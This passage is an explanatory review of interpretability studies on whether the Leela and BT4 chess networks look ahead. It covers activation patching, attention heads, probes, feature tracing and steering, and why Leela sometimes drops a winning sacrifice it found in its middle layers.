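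The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, from 47% to 83%. Usually this is because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent has taken it. Nearly all the effects are weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles, so the results are mostly about sacrifices.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In Jenner and colleagues' example puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the black king on h8. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the h-file, the column the king is on, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. The first move loses a knight and is good only because of the rook move that follows.

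Activation patching needs a second position to take activations from. If the two positions differ in many ways, patching almost anything will change the output. If the difference is obvious, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks g6, patching will pick out whatever part of the network detects simple threats. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred alterations of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They also discarded alterations that made the position much better for the player, because these usually just create a different excellent move. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

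In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there stands between h4, the rook's future square, and the black king. The rook can still move to h4, but it no longer gives check, and the knight sacrifice achieves nothing.

The researchers then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations with those from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 had the most effect, as it must, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, patching g6 had the most effect, which is also unsurprising, since the network computes the knight move's score partly from the activations on g6. But in the middle layers, patching h4 had the most effect. The two positions are identical on h4, so its activations can matter only because earlier layers have brought information there from other squares.

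The same sequence appeared across the whole set. Patching the target square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 13%. The researchers also took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against the one with the largest effect among the 61 others.

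The effect varies a lot between puzzles. In the podcast interview *38.3* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles show essentially no effect even after all the filtering, while in others a small intervention lowers the probability of the correct move from 50% or 60% to about 10% or less. Jenner could explain many of the failures after looking at them individually, but acknowledged that this need not convince anyone else.

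### The missing reply

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the squares of the second move, the opponent's reply. This is puzzling, because a player who calculates the example has to consider the pawn taking on g6, which opens the file for the rook. In most of the puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, so the researchers could not have separated an effect of the reply from that of the first move. But even in the puzzles where the two squares differ, the reply's target did not stand out.

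They offer two explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs to store little about it, or removing it from the calculation may not make the first move look any worse, since all the other replies are worse for the opponent. A third possible explanation is that patching reveals only information that differs between the two positions. In the example, the pawn can capture on g6 whether or not there is a piece on h6, so Leela could represent that capture the same way in both runs, and swapping the representation would change nothing. The weak result is therefore poor evidence that Leela ignores the reply, but there is still no direct evidence that Leela represents this middle step of the supposed line.

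### Heads that carry information between moves

If h4 holds important information in the middle layers and g6 holds it later, something must move it from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately, and patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. They noticed that this head often moves information from the target square of the third move to the target square of the first. In 29.8% of puzzles, the entry for this connection was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention entries.

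Ablating this entry lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits, since the third-move square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first-move square matters more after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one. The network itself does all of this in a single pass.

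The effect is large for a change to a single number, but it was below 1.5 in most puzzles, so other components must have a similar function or the network must often not need this one. The effect also depends on the sacrifices, because in puzzles where the first and second moves have different targets, the result reverses and zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing the one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in those positions. They also tested whether the head was sending the information to the target of the opponent's reply instead, and that connection mattered even less.

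Other heads seem to deal with what happens after the third move. The researchers inspected attention tables in random positions and found 22 heads in which squares attend mainly to squares a knight's move away, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They call these *piece-movement heads*. These patterns are unremarkable on their own, because the input already describes which squares are a move apart. It would be more interesting if Leela used the heads for pieces that have not yet arrived.

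To find out, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's target square in the heads that match the piece making that move. For a rook going from d4 to h4, this means cutting every connection out of h4 in all 29 rook heads except the one to d4, so that the network could still register the rook move but not what the rook would do on h4. They tested only puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move, so that there would be later moves to work out.

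The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other piece types had little effect, as did blocking a random square. The comparison with other piece types is the study's most informative control, because if the third-move square were important only for some general reason, such as being close to the enemy king, the choice of heads should matter less. The result suggests that the network processes the square according to the piece that will be there two turns later. However, the intervention is broad, affecting over a thousand attention entries at once, and the same heads probably have simpler functions too.

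### Reading the third move from the activations

The patching results show that the third-move square holds something Leela needs, but not what it is. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to identify the third move. They modelled the probe on L12H12, which decides how much to pass from one square to another by comparing the activations of the two. Given the target square t₁ of the first move, the probe estimates the probability that square y is the target t₃ of the third:

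Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations for square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the same list for the first move's target square. U and V are learned tables of numbers that reduce each list to 32 numbers. Multiplying the two short lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for y, and the softmax function converts the 64 scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The learned constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out in the softmax. The probe is called bilinear because its score depends linearly on each square's activations when the other's are fixed. A second probe of the same form then finds the square that the moving piece comes from, given where it lands.

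The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the target square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%. Guessing at random among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even a random network passes on some useful information about the board, but far too little to explain the 92%. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached 90%.

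The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The filtering removed puzzles where the third move was hard to predict from the first, so the figure does not apply to chess positions in general. A random network is also a weak baseline because it has learned no chess. A trained network might hold, for each square, a signal such as "a rook can come here with check", and a probe could use that to name the third move even if the network had not singled out that move. A probe on a trained network that fails these puzzles would be a more informative comparison.

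The probe also doesn't show that Leela uses the information about future moves. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often harms its play, but that arbitrary changes can do as much harm. The evidence that Leela uses the information therefore comes from the patching and the attention heads.

### A learned pattern or a calculation?

A reader of Jenner's post accepted the experiments but not the conclusion. The reader argued that strong players recognise the knight sacrifice at a glance, and that Leela could have learned it as one pattern spanning several moves. Roughly, the pattern would be that knight to g6 is good when the king is on h8, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, the network would learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6. Such a network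 would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would damage it in the same way. It would differ from a network that followed the moves only in new situations, where the latter could detect a block by a bishop even if no training game had contained one.

Jenner replied that the two possibilities are ends of a continuous range. A pattern might apply only to these exact squares, or also to their mirror image, or to any piece landing on g6, or to rook checkmates in general, and a general enough pattern can reasonably be called an algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed to the attention heads as mechanisms shared across many different positions.

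The objection is sound against the patching result alone. It is weaker against the attention-head evidence, because if Leela only stored separate patterns, there would be no reason to expect the same connection, or the same set of rook heads, to matter across thousands of unrelated puzzles. However, these shared parts do not show that Leela uses a general procedure, since many separate patterns could rely on the same rook heads for information about which squares a rook controls.

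The reader also proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, with one type of combination removed from the examples for the second task. The network should still recognise checkmates of the missing type if it follows its own predicted moves to the end, but not if it relies on patterns. The reader expected the network to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing type was narrow, but was unsure about a broad type, such as all checkmates along the back row.

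For these puzzles, the evidence of look-ahead is good. Leela's choice of move depends on information at the square it will move to on its following turn, and that information reflects which piece will go there. This is also a modest kind of plan, because one of Leela's own future moves influences its present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares this line with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later examined longer and alternative lines.

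### Rook to h4, or checkmate?

In the example, the third move also ends the game. Representations of "the rook goes to h4" and "checkmate" could be on the same square and affect the same decision, and patching that square would remove both. The altered position gives limited evidence about what the square represents. A piece on h6 changes what the rook achieves on h4 but does not prevent it from getting there. Patching h4 still has a large effect, so its activations must carry more than the fact that the rook can reach the square. The extra information could equally be that the move is checkmate, that the line from h4 to the king is open, or that a rook on h4 would be strong. The patch replaces all 768 activations at once, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

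Leela's value head estimates the chance of winning. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the change in the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move. The pattern was much the same. For example, removing L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49, which would reduce a 50% chance of winning to 38%. So information about the third move contributes to both Leela's estimate of the result and its choice of move. The researchers had expected this, because the value and policy heads share the whole body of the network. The finding does not show that Leela chooses a move because of the result it predicts.

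Jenner described a more suggestive trial to Filan. The team set up a few puzzles with two different first moves that each begin a checkmating sequence. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the separate effects would predict. A network would behave this way if some part of it represented that a win was available by at least one route. Such a signal would be closer to a represented outcome than anything in the published experiments. But the team tried this on only a handful of positions, did not test it systematically, and measured Leela's evaluation rather than its choice of move.

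If Leela represented an outcome as its target, changing that outcome should make it choose a different move that suits the new one, as marking a new square sent the maze mouse down a different corridor. Nearly all of the interventions on Leela instead make the correct move less likely, and Jenner confirmed to Filan that the team had no result in which an edit led Leela to play some other intended move. The experiments also don't show how the third move influences the first. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate and find the move that prepares it, or it might start from a candidate move and check what follows. Sandmann and colleagues also found that Leela sometimes reaches the winning move in its middle layers and then plays another, so a correct line does not always decide the move.

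Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains a general search with a replaceable goal, and notes that it could compare lines of play without representing the aim of winning anywhere. Jenner also thinks the results don't show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning. Little in training required the network to separate the two, because checkmate won every game in which it occurred. The network never had to store checkmate's value as something that could change, and could instead have built that value into thousands of separate judgements about which squares and lines matter.

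## How far does Leela look ahead, and does it compare lines of play?

Jenner and colleagues looked for a representation of one future move along one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, applies the same tools to the same network to test whether it also represents later moves, and whether it follows two lines when two moves look about equally good.

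Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead. Like the earlier study, Cruz counts half-moves, so the seventh is Leela's own fourth move, the end of what a chess player would call a four-move combination.

### The fifth and seventh moves

For the third and fifth moves, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected. Few of these had a seventh move, so Cruz collected another 2,200 from the full Lichess database of 4 million, using looser filters. The weak network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but there was no minimum for the fifth and seventh. In some of these puzzles Leela may have favoured a different continuation, which would make a seventh-move signal harder to find.

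Sacrifices had behaved differently from other puzzles in the earlier study, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares their moves land on, numbering each new square in order. In a 112 puzzle, Leela moves a piece to one square, the opponent captures it there, and Leela then moves to another square, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. Cruz analysed only groups with at least 50 puzzles.

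Patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most puzzle groups, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was large in 11223 puzzles, where Leela gives up two pieces in a row and then moves elsewhere, and barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where Leela's fifth move captures a piece that the opponent has just moved. The effects of patching the third move's target square followed the same order across groups, and those for the seventh roughly did. The effect may be weak in 11233 puzzles because capturing a piece that has just moved is often obvious, so the network needs to store little about it in advance.

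The effects also shrink for moves further ahead. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most groups, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a copy with random weights. A random network is a weak baseline, so the probe adds little evidence. The evidence is reasonably good for the fifth move, but for the seventh it consists mainly of small patching effects.

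Cruz found, as the earlier study had, that patching the squares of the opponent's moves had no clear effect of its own in any group. But in puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz's probes located the opponent's moves with high accuracy. Leela's activations therefore contain information about the opponent's replies, though nobody has shown that Leela uses it. The fourth move in the line, which is the opponent's, was harder to decode than the fifth, which is Leela's. This is odd because if Leela worked through the line one move at a time, the fifth move would normally depend on the fourth.

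The attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In some groups of puzzles it also carries information from the fifth move's square, and in a few, weakly, from the seventh's. It matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in the others. In three-move puzzles, patching L12H12 in the 112 group had the largest average effect of any head, 0.73, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%.

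Leela uses one head at several distances, which suggests that it has not learned a separate mechanism for each depth. But a head that responds to any square from which a piece could deliver checkmate would also work at several distances, without following the moves in order. Some groups, including 12334 and 12344, don't fit the pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

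### Two good first moves

In a post about the original study, Jenner describes how Leela might look ahead without searching. It could follow a single promising line and, if that line turned out badly, default to a safe alternative. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the study could not test this because each of its puzzles had one clearly best line.

Cruz therefore looked for puzzles with two branches, A and B. Leela had to give at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and, after either one, at least 70% to a particular reply and a particular third move. The first and third moves of the two branches had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required each puzzle's altered version to work for both branches, so that neither the solution nor the alteration would favour one branch for an unrelated reason. Of 4,062,423 puzzles,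 609 remained. The published patching results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

Patching the target square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching A's made it more likely to choose B. This is expected, since the network calculates each move's score partly from its target square. But patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect as patching the first, so information about where B leads seems to affect the choice between A and B.

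This result has a simpler explanation than a comparison of outcomes. Leela's move probabilities come from a softmax, so when one move's score falls, the other moves' probabilities rise. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. A gains 18 points although its score hasn't changed. Measuring the scores before the softmax would show whether damage to one line changes the network's assessment of the other.

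Averaging over puzzles causes a second problem. If Leela looked along only line A in some puzzles and only line B in others, the average would show effects for both lines, even though Leela never followed both in the same position. Ruling this out would require showing that both third-move squares matter in the same puzzle.

L12H12 seemed to pass little information between the two branches in these puzzles. The Lichess database contained no positions where two different first moves each lead to checkmate by a sacrifice, so Cruz composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the third move of one branch with the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela evaluates several winning lines together. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few artificial positions, in some of which Leela chose neither mate.

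### Breaking BT4 into readable features

In both studies, the researchers chose in advance which squares and moves to examine. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to trace everything that contributes to a move. They studied BT4, a newer and larger Leela network that also has 15 layers. Without search, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. These figures do not measure how far BT4 looks ahead, because a network can find the first move of a long combination without calculating it to the end.

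Besides attention, each layer of BT4 has a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. A single activation in either part usually has no clear meaning. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each part that imitates its output using a small number of *features*. For the feed-forward part, the substitute computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E),  ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the original part's input and ŷ is the imitation of its output. W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D are learned numbers. On each square, TopK keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 features and sets the rest to zero. The attention substitute works on the same principle and also shows which square each feature draws its information from.

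Many of the features are easy to describe. One is active exactly where the opponent has a knight, and another marks squares that a bishop can reach. Three chess players rated consistency on a five-point scale, giving the feed-forward features an average of 4.15 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The imitation accounts for more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, so it could leave nearly 40% unexplained in the worst layers.

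Lin and colleagues build what they call a *reasoning pathway* for one candidate move. They first remove each active feature from the real network, one at a time, and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their case study. Then they remove each of these again and link it to any later feature that changes by more than 10%. The resulting map shows what the move's probability depends on. Some of its features concern future moves, but many describe the current position.

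In one example, BT4 solves a puzzle of the same kind as in the original Leela study, with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. The pathway for the sacrifice contains features for the rook's attack from h4 and an attention feature that passes this information back to g6. It also represents that Black's pawn on h7 covers g6, which lets Black reply by taking the knight. This supports the earlier account in a second network.

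### Separate pathways for different moves

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves across many positions. *Path overlap* is the number of features the two pathways share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move:

| Positions | Mean overlap | Features shared, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
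| Top move ahead by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features drawn at random | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The other two measures are the average effect of removing a feature on later features. *Path cohesion* is the effect within the same pathway, and *path coupling* is the effect between two different pathways. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every kind of position. Where BT4 strongly preferred one move, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%.

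Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about its candidate moves in parallel. In their measurements, different moves do depend on mostly separate computations, but much of this separation follows from the network's design. BT4 scores a move from the squares where it starts and ends, so features that matter for different moves tend to be on different squares. This also explains why overlap is highest when two moves share a starting square.

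A network that had only learned which moves suit which kinds of position could produce the same figures. One set of features might recognise positions that favour a knight move and another might recognise positions that favour a queen move, with neither representing what happens next. The two pathways would be separate and internally connected, and the softmax would still give the higher-scoring move more probability.

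### A checkmate in second place

Lin and colleagues' main case study shows that parallel processing can fall far short of comparing results. White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). White's bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 cannot take it because a black knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, but it gives 35.8% to fxg7, a pawn capture of that knight, and 26.1% to Qxd7, another queen capture.

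In the pathway for Qxh7, three attention features carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection lowered the mate's probability to 23.4%, and subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends. Copying its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered the probability to 9.3%. BT4's preference for Qxh7 therefore depends on some of the facts that make it mate.

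White's own pawn on g2 mattered most, even though it has no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised Qxh7 to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects it raised Qxh7 to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's position seem secure, so BT4 prefers a cautious continuation. This resembles the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in the late layers of the older network.

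Removing the pawn feature raised Qxh7 by nearly 62 points, but their tests of this explanation produced much smaller effects. They suspected that the pawn affected the decision partly through a feature for queen exchanges, but suppressing that feature directly raised Qxh7 by only 3.6 points. Copying a feature for rook and queen threats from g2 to g7 lowered fxg7 by 3.2 points. How the pawn affects the decision therefore remains mostly unknown.

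If BT4 ranked these three moves by their outcomes, no move should rank above checkmate. Another move could at best tie with it, if it also won by force, because Leela's value head predicts only the result and not how quickly it comes. But even then, a harmless pawn should not make the difference between 29% and 92%. This is a single position, chosen because it was ambiguous, and BT4 almost always finds a mate in one, but it is still a clear example of a network processing several moves in parallel, including the winning one, and ranking them by something other than their results.

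### Would changing a line's outcome change the choice?

To compare lines by outcome, the network would need to represent how each one ends on a common scale. The nearest candidates are two features that Lin and colleagues found in BT4's last layer. One is active across the whole board when the network predicts a value above 0.8, close to a certain win, and the other when the predicted value is below −0.8, close to a certain loss. The high-value feature is correct in 89.9% of the cases where it is active, but it is active in only 41.6% of the cases where it should be. For the low-value feature, the figures are 83.1% and 77.7%.

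These features seem to describe the position as a whole, and none is attached to a particular move. They appear only in the last layer, too late to guide the calculation of a line, and may just prepare the value head's output. Lin and colleagues do not report editing the features to see whether BT4 chooses a different move.

In the interview with Jenner, Filan proposed a more direct test of comparison. In a position with two routes to checkmate, one starting with a knight move and the other with a rook move, a researcher would interfere with the future knight move and see whether the network switched to the rook. Cruz's two-branch experiment is similar. But as the softmax example shows, the network could switch just because the knight move's score fell.

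A stronger test would leave both lines in place and change only the network's predicted result for one of them. If Leela compares outcomes, changing line A's predicted result from a win to a draw should lower the score of A's first move, and Leela should switch to B only if B's predicted result is still better. If both lines are then predicted to end in a draw, Leela should no longer prefer B. The same edit should also work on either line, since comparing them would require a shared scale.

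Nobody has yet done this experiment on Leela or found a signal for the outcome of a single line that a researcher could edit. The closest result is Jenner's informal trial with two mating sequences. Jenner told Filan that the team never made the trial systematic because suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically. So far, the evidence supports look-ahead in Leela, probably along more than one line, but not a search that chooses between lines by their outcomes.

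## Why does Leela sometimes find the winning move and play another?

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results don't show what happens to look-ahead when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which look-ahead seems to work but Leela still doesn't play the winning move.

### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head turns the final layer's activations into move probabilities. The *logit lens* applies this step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the output the network would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Researchers first used the method on language models. It works there because each layer adds its result to a running total, so the activations keep roughly the same format throughout the network.

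Leela needs an adapted version, because its layers also rescale the running total itself. If h stands for the activations that enter a layer, the layer computes

h′ = Norm(2.34 h + Attention(h))

h_next = Norm(2.34 h′ + FeedForward(h′))

Norm brings each square's activations to a standard size and then multiplies them by learned numbers. Activations taken straight from a middle layer would reach the policy head in the wrong form because they have not been through the later rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the Attention and FeedForward terms of all later layers to zero but kept the Norm steps, so the activations go through the remaining rescalings without gaining new information.

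The researchers tested whether these readings were meaningful by using each layer's preferred moves to play chess, first against the other layers and then as bots on Lichess. They number the layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is second to last. Ratings are in Elo, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Move read after | Tournament rating | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
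| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2268 | 2237 |

Playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and the last few layers add more than half of the final rating. The top move also changes a lot between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the top move is a losing queen check after layer 10 and a rook move after layer 12. The sacrifice reaches 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the output. A move read from an intermediate layer is therefore provisional, and usually much worse than the network's final move.

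### 8,648 forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They searched for these among the difficult puzzles selected by Jenner and colleagues' filter. To ensure that Leela could play the rest of the solution, they also required it to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves.

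Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. About half of the checkmates take only two moves. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead.

In one example, the player can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. Leela gives this move a probability of 88.3% after layer 12, 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the output. Its final choice, at 37.0%, is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses.

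In this example, the winning capture already has 46% probability after layer 0, but nearly all the rest is on three other queen captures, which all lose. A general preference for captures would explain these probabilities without any look-ahead. A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct move ranks first after even one intermediate layer, so some puzzles must qualify by luck. The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles.

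The share of forgotten puzzles in which the correct move leads rises to 63.4% after the final layer's attention step. Only the feed-forward step then remains before the policy head, and by definition none of these puzzles is still solved after it. So in most forgotten puzzles, the correct move loses its lead at that last step.

### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela gets wrong

To find out whether look-ahead contributes to the forgotten solutions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on them. All three gave similar results to those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects:

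- Patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move far more than patching other squares did. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square.
- Ablating the single L12H12 attention entry that links the third move to the first lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, this one entry mattered more than the head's other 4,095 entries together.
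- Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

In the f1 example, ablating that one entry reduced the probability Leela gave the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the original probability depended partly on look-ahead.

These tests show that look-ahead is active, but the intermediate solution might still come from something simpler. The researchers checked this in 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Ablating the L12H12 entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they ablated all the head's other entries instead. Ablating the L12H12 entry together with the matching entry in a second head raised the share to 44.4%. The researchers reasonably treat these figures as lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes,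 but in more than half of these puzzles nobody has shown that the intermediate solution needed look-ahead.

### Steering Leela away from safe moves

Since Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safe play. They measured this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the chess engine that scores positions by formulas people wrote by hand. It has separate terms for concepts such as king safety and threats. If a move m leads from position s to position s′, its effect on a concept c is

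Δc_m = c(s′) − c(s)

A layer's *concept preference* is the average of this effect over all legal moves, weighted by the probability π_ℓ(m) that the reading from layer ℓ gives each move:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) Δc_m

Suppose there are only two legal moves. One improves the player's king safety by 20 points and the other worsens it by 40. A layer that gives each move a 50% probability has a preference of −10 for king safety, while one that gives the safer move 90% has a preference of +14.

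Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent's pieces or exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then steered the network against the shift. They changed the activations on every square to

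h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α · E‖h_ℓ‖ · v

v = E[∇Δc_L] / ‖E[∇Δc_L]‖

Δc_L is the concept preference of the full network. The gradient ∇Δc_L gives the direction in which a small change to the activations of layer ℓ would raise this preference fastest, and E stands for an average over ordinary game positions. The vector v is the average direction, scaled to length 1. E‖h_ℓ‖ is the average size of the activations, so α = −0.5 pushes them against the preference by half that size.

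The most effective edit, made at layer 13, reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. Steering in random directions had much less effect. At the best fixed strength, α = −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it.

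The recovery rate is strong evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. However, the edit also solved puzzles that no layer had solved before. In the general set, it solved 34.4% of these and 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, which implies that about 240 of the 519 gains came from the previously unsolved group. Part of the benefit must therefore come from making Leela play more boldly, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices, checks or captures, but might not help in ordinary games.

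Steering Leela at layer 2 gives better evidence that the final layer overrides the correct move. Steering towards moves that expose the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, although Leela then failed 186 puzzles it had solved before. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. So steering worked mainly by weakening the final layer's suppression of the correct move.

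### The value head prefers the move Leela rejects

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. These ratings come from running the network again on each new position, so they are not available to the policy head when it chooses a move. They therefore don't show that Leela had identified the winning move when it chose another.

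At the puzzle position itself, the two heads largely agree:

| Average value-head estimate | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw, at the puzzle position | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss, at the puzzle position | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The value head gives little sign of a win until the sacrifice is on the board. Sandmann and colleagues explain its estimate with the Bellman equation, which says that a position's value is the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each one:

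V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s → m)

Calculating the right-hand side from Leela's own move probabilities gives an average chance of winning the forgotten puzzles of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 points, because Leela gives it an average probability of 16.9% and usually estimates a high chance of winning after it. On average, then, the value head's estimate matches a forecast of the result if Leela plays as it usually does, and does not signal that a win is available.

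Training does not force the two heads to agree. AlphaZero, the game-playing system whose method Leela follows, learns by minimising

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z, and the second compares the policy's probabilities p with the search's visit shares π. The third only keeps the weights θ small. No term compares v with p. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses and found positions where the policy picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The two outputs contradict each other on a single input, which is not the case with the 97.0% figure for Leela. This shows that a policy can choose well without following the same network's value estimate.

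### What the training search would have chosen

Training might also explain the failure. Leela's policy learned to imitate a search, so if that search avoided these sacrifices, the policy would have learned to avoid them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles.

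These positions most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, the training target would have overwhelmingly favoured the solution. More plausibly, Leela learned a preference that suits ordinary positions and applies it to unusual ones where it is wrong. The final layer is useful elsewhere, since without it Leela would pick the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it now solves. The layer also moves the policy closer to the training target in most of those puzzles, but further away in 77.5% of the forgotten ones.

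Search corrects most of these errors when Leela plays as a full engine. The engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can search up to 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it can search up to 800. The search tries the sacrifice, evaluates the resulting position and uses that favorable evaluation to choose the move. No one has identified a comparable step in the network's single pass.

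In the forgotten puzzles, as in BT4's missed mate in one, information about the winning line raises the score of its first move, but other influences outweigh it. This looks more like adding up learned considerations than choosing a move to bring about one outcome.

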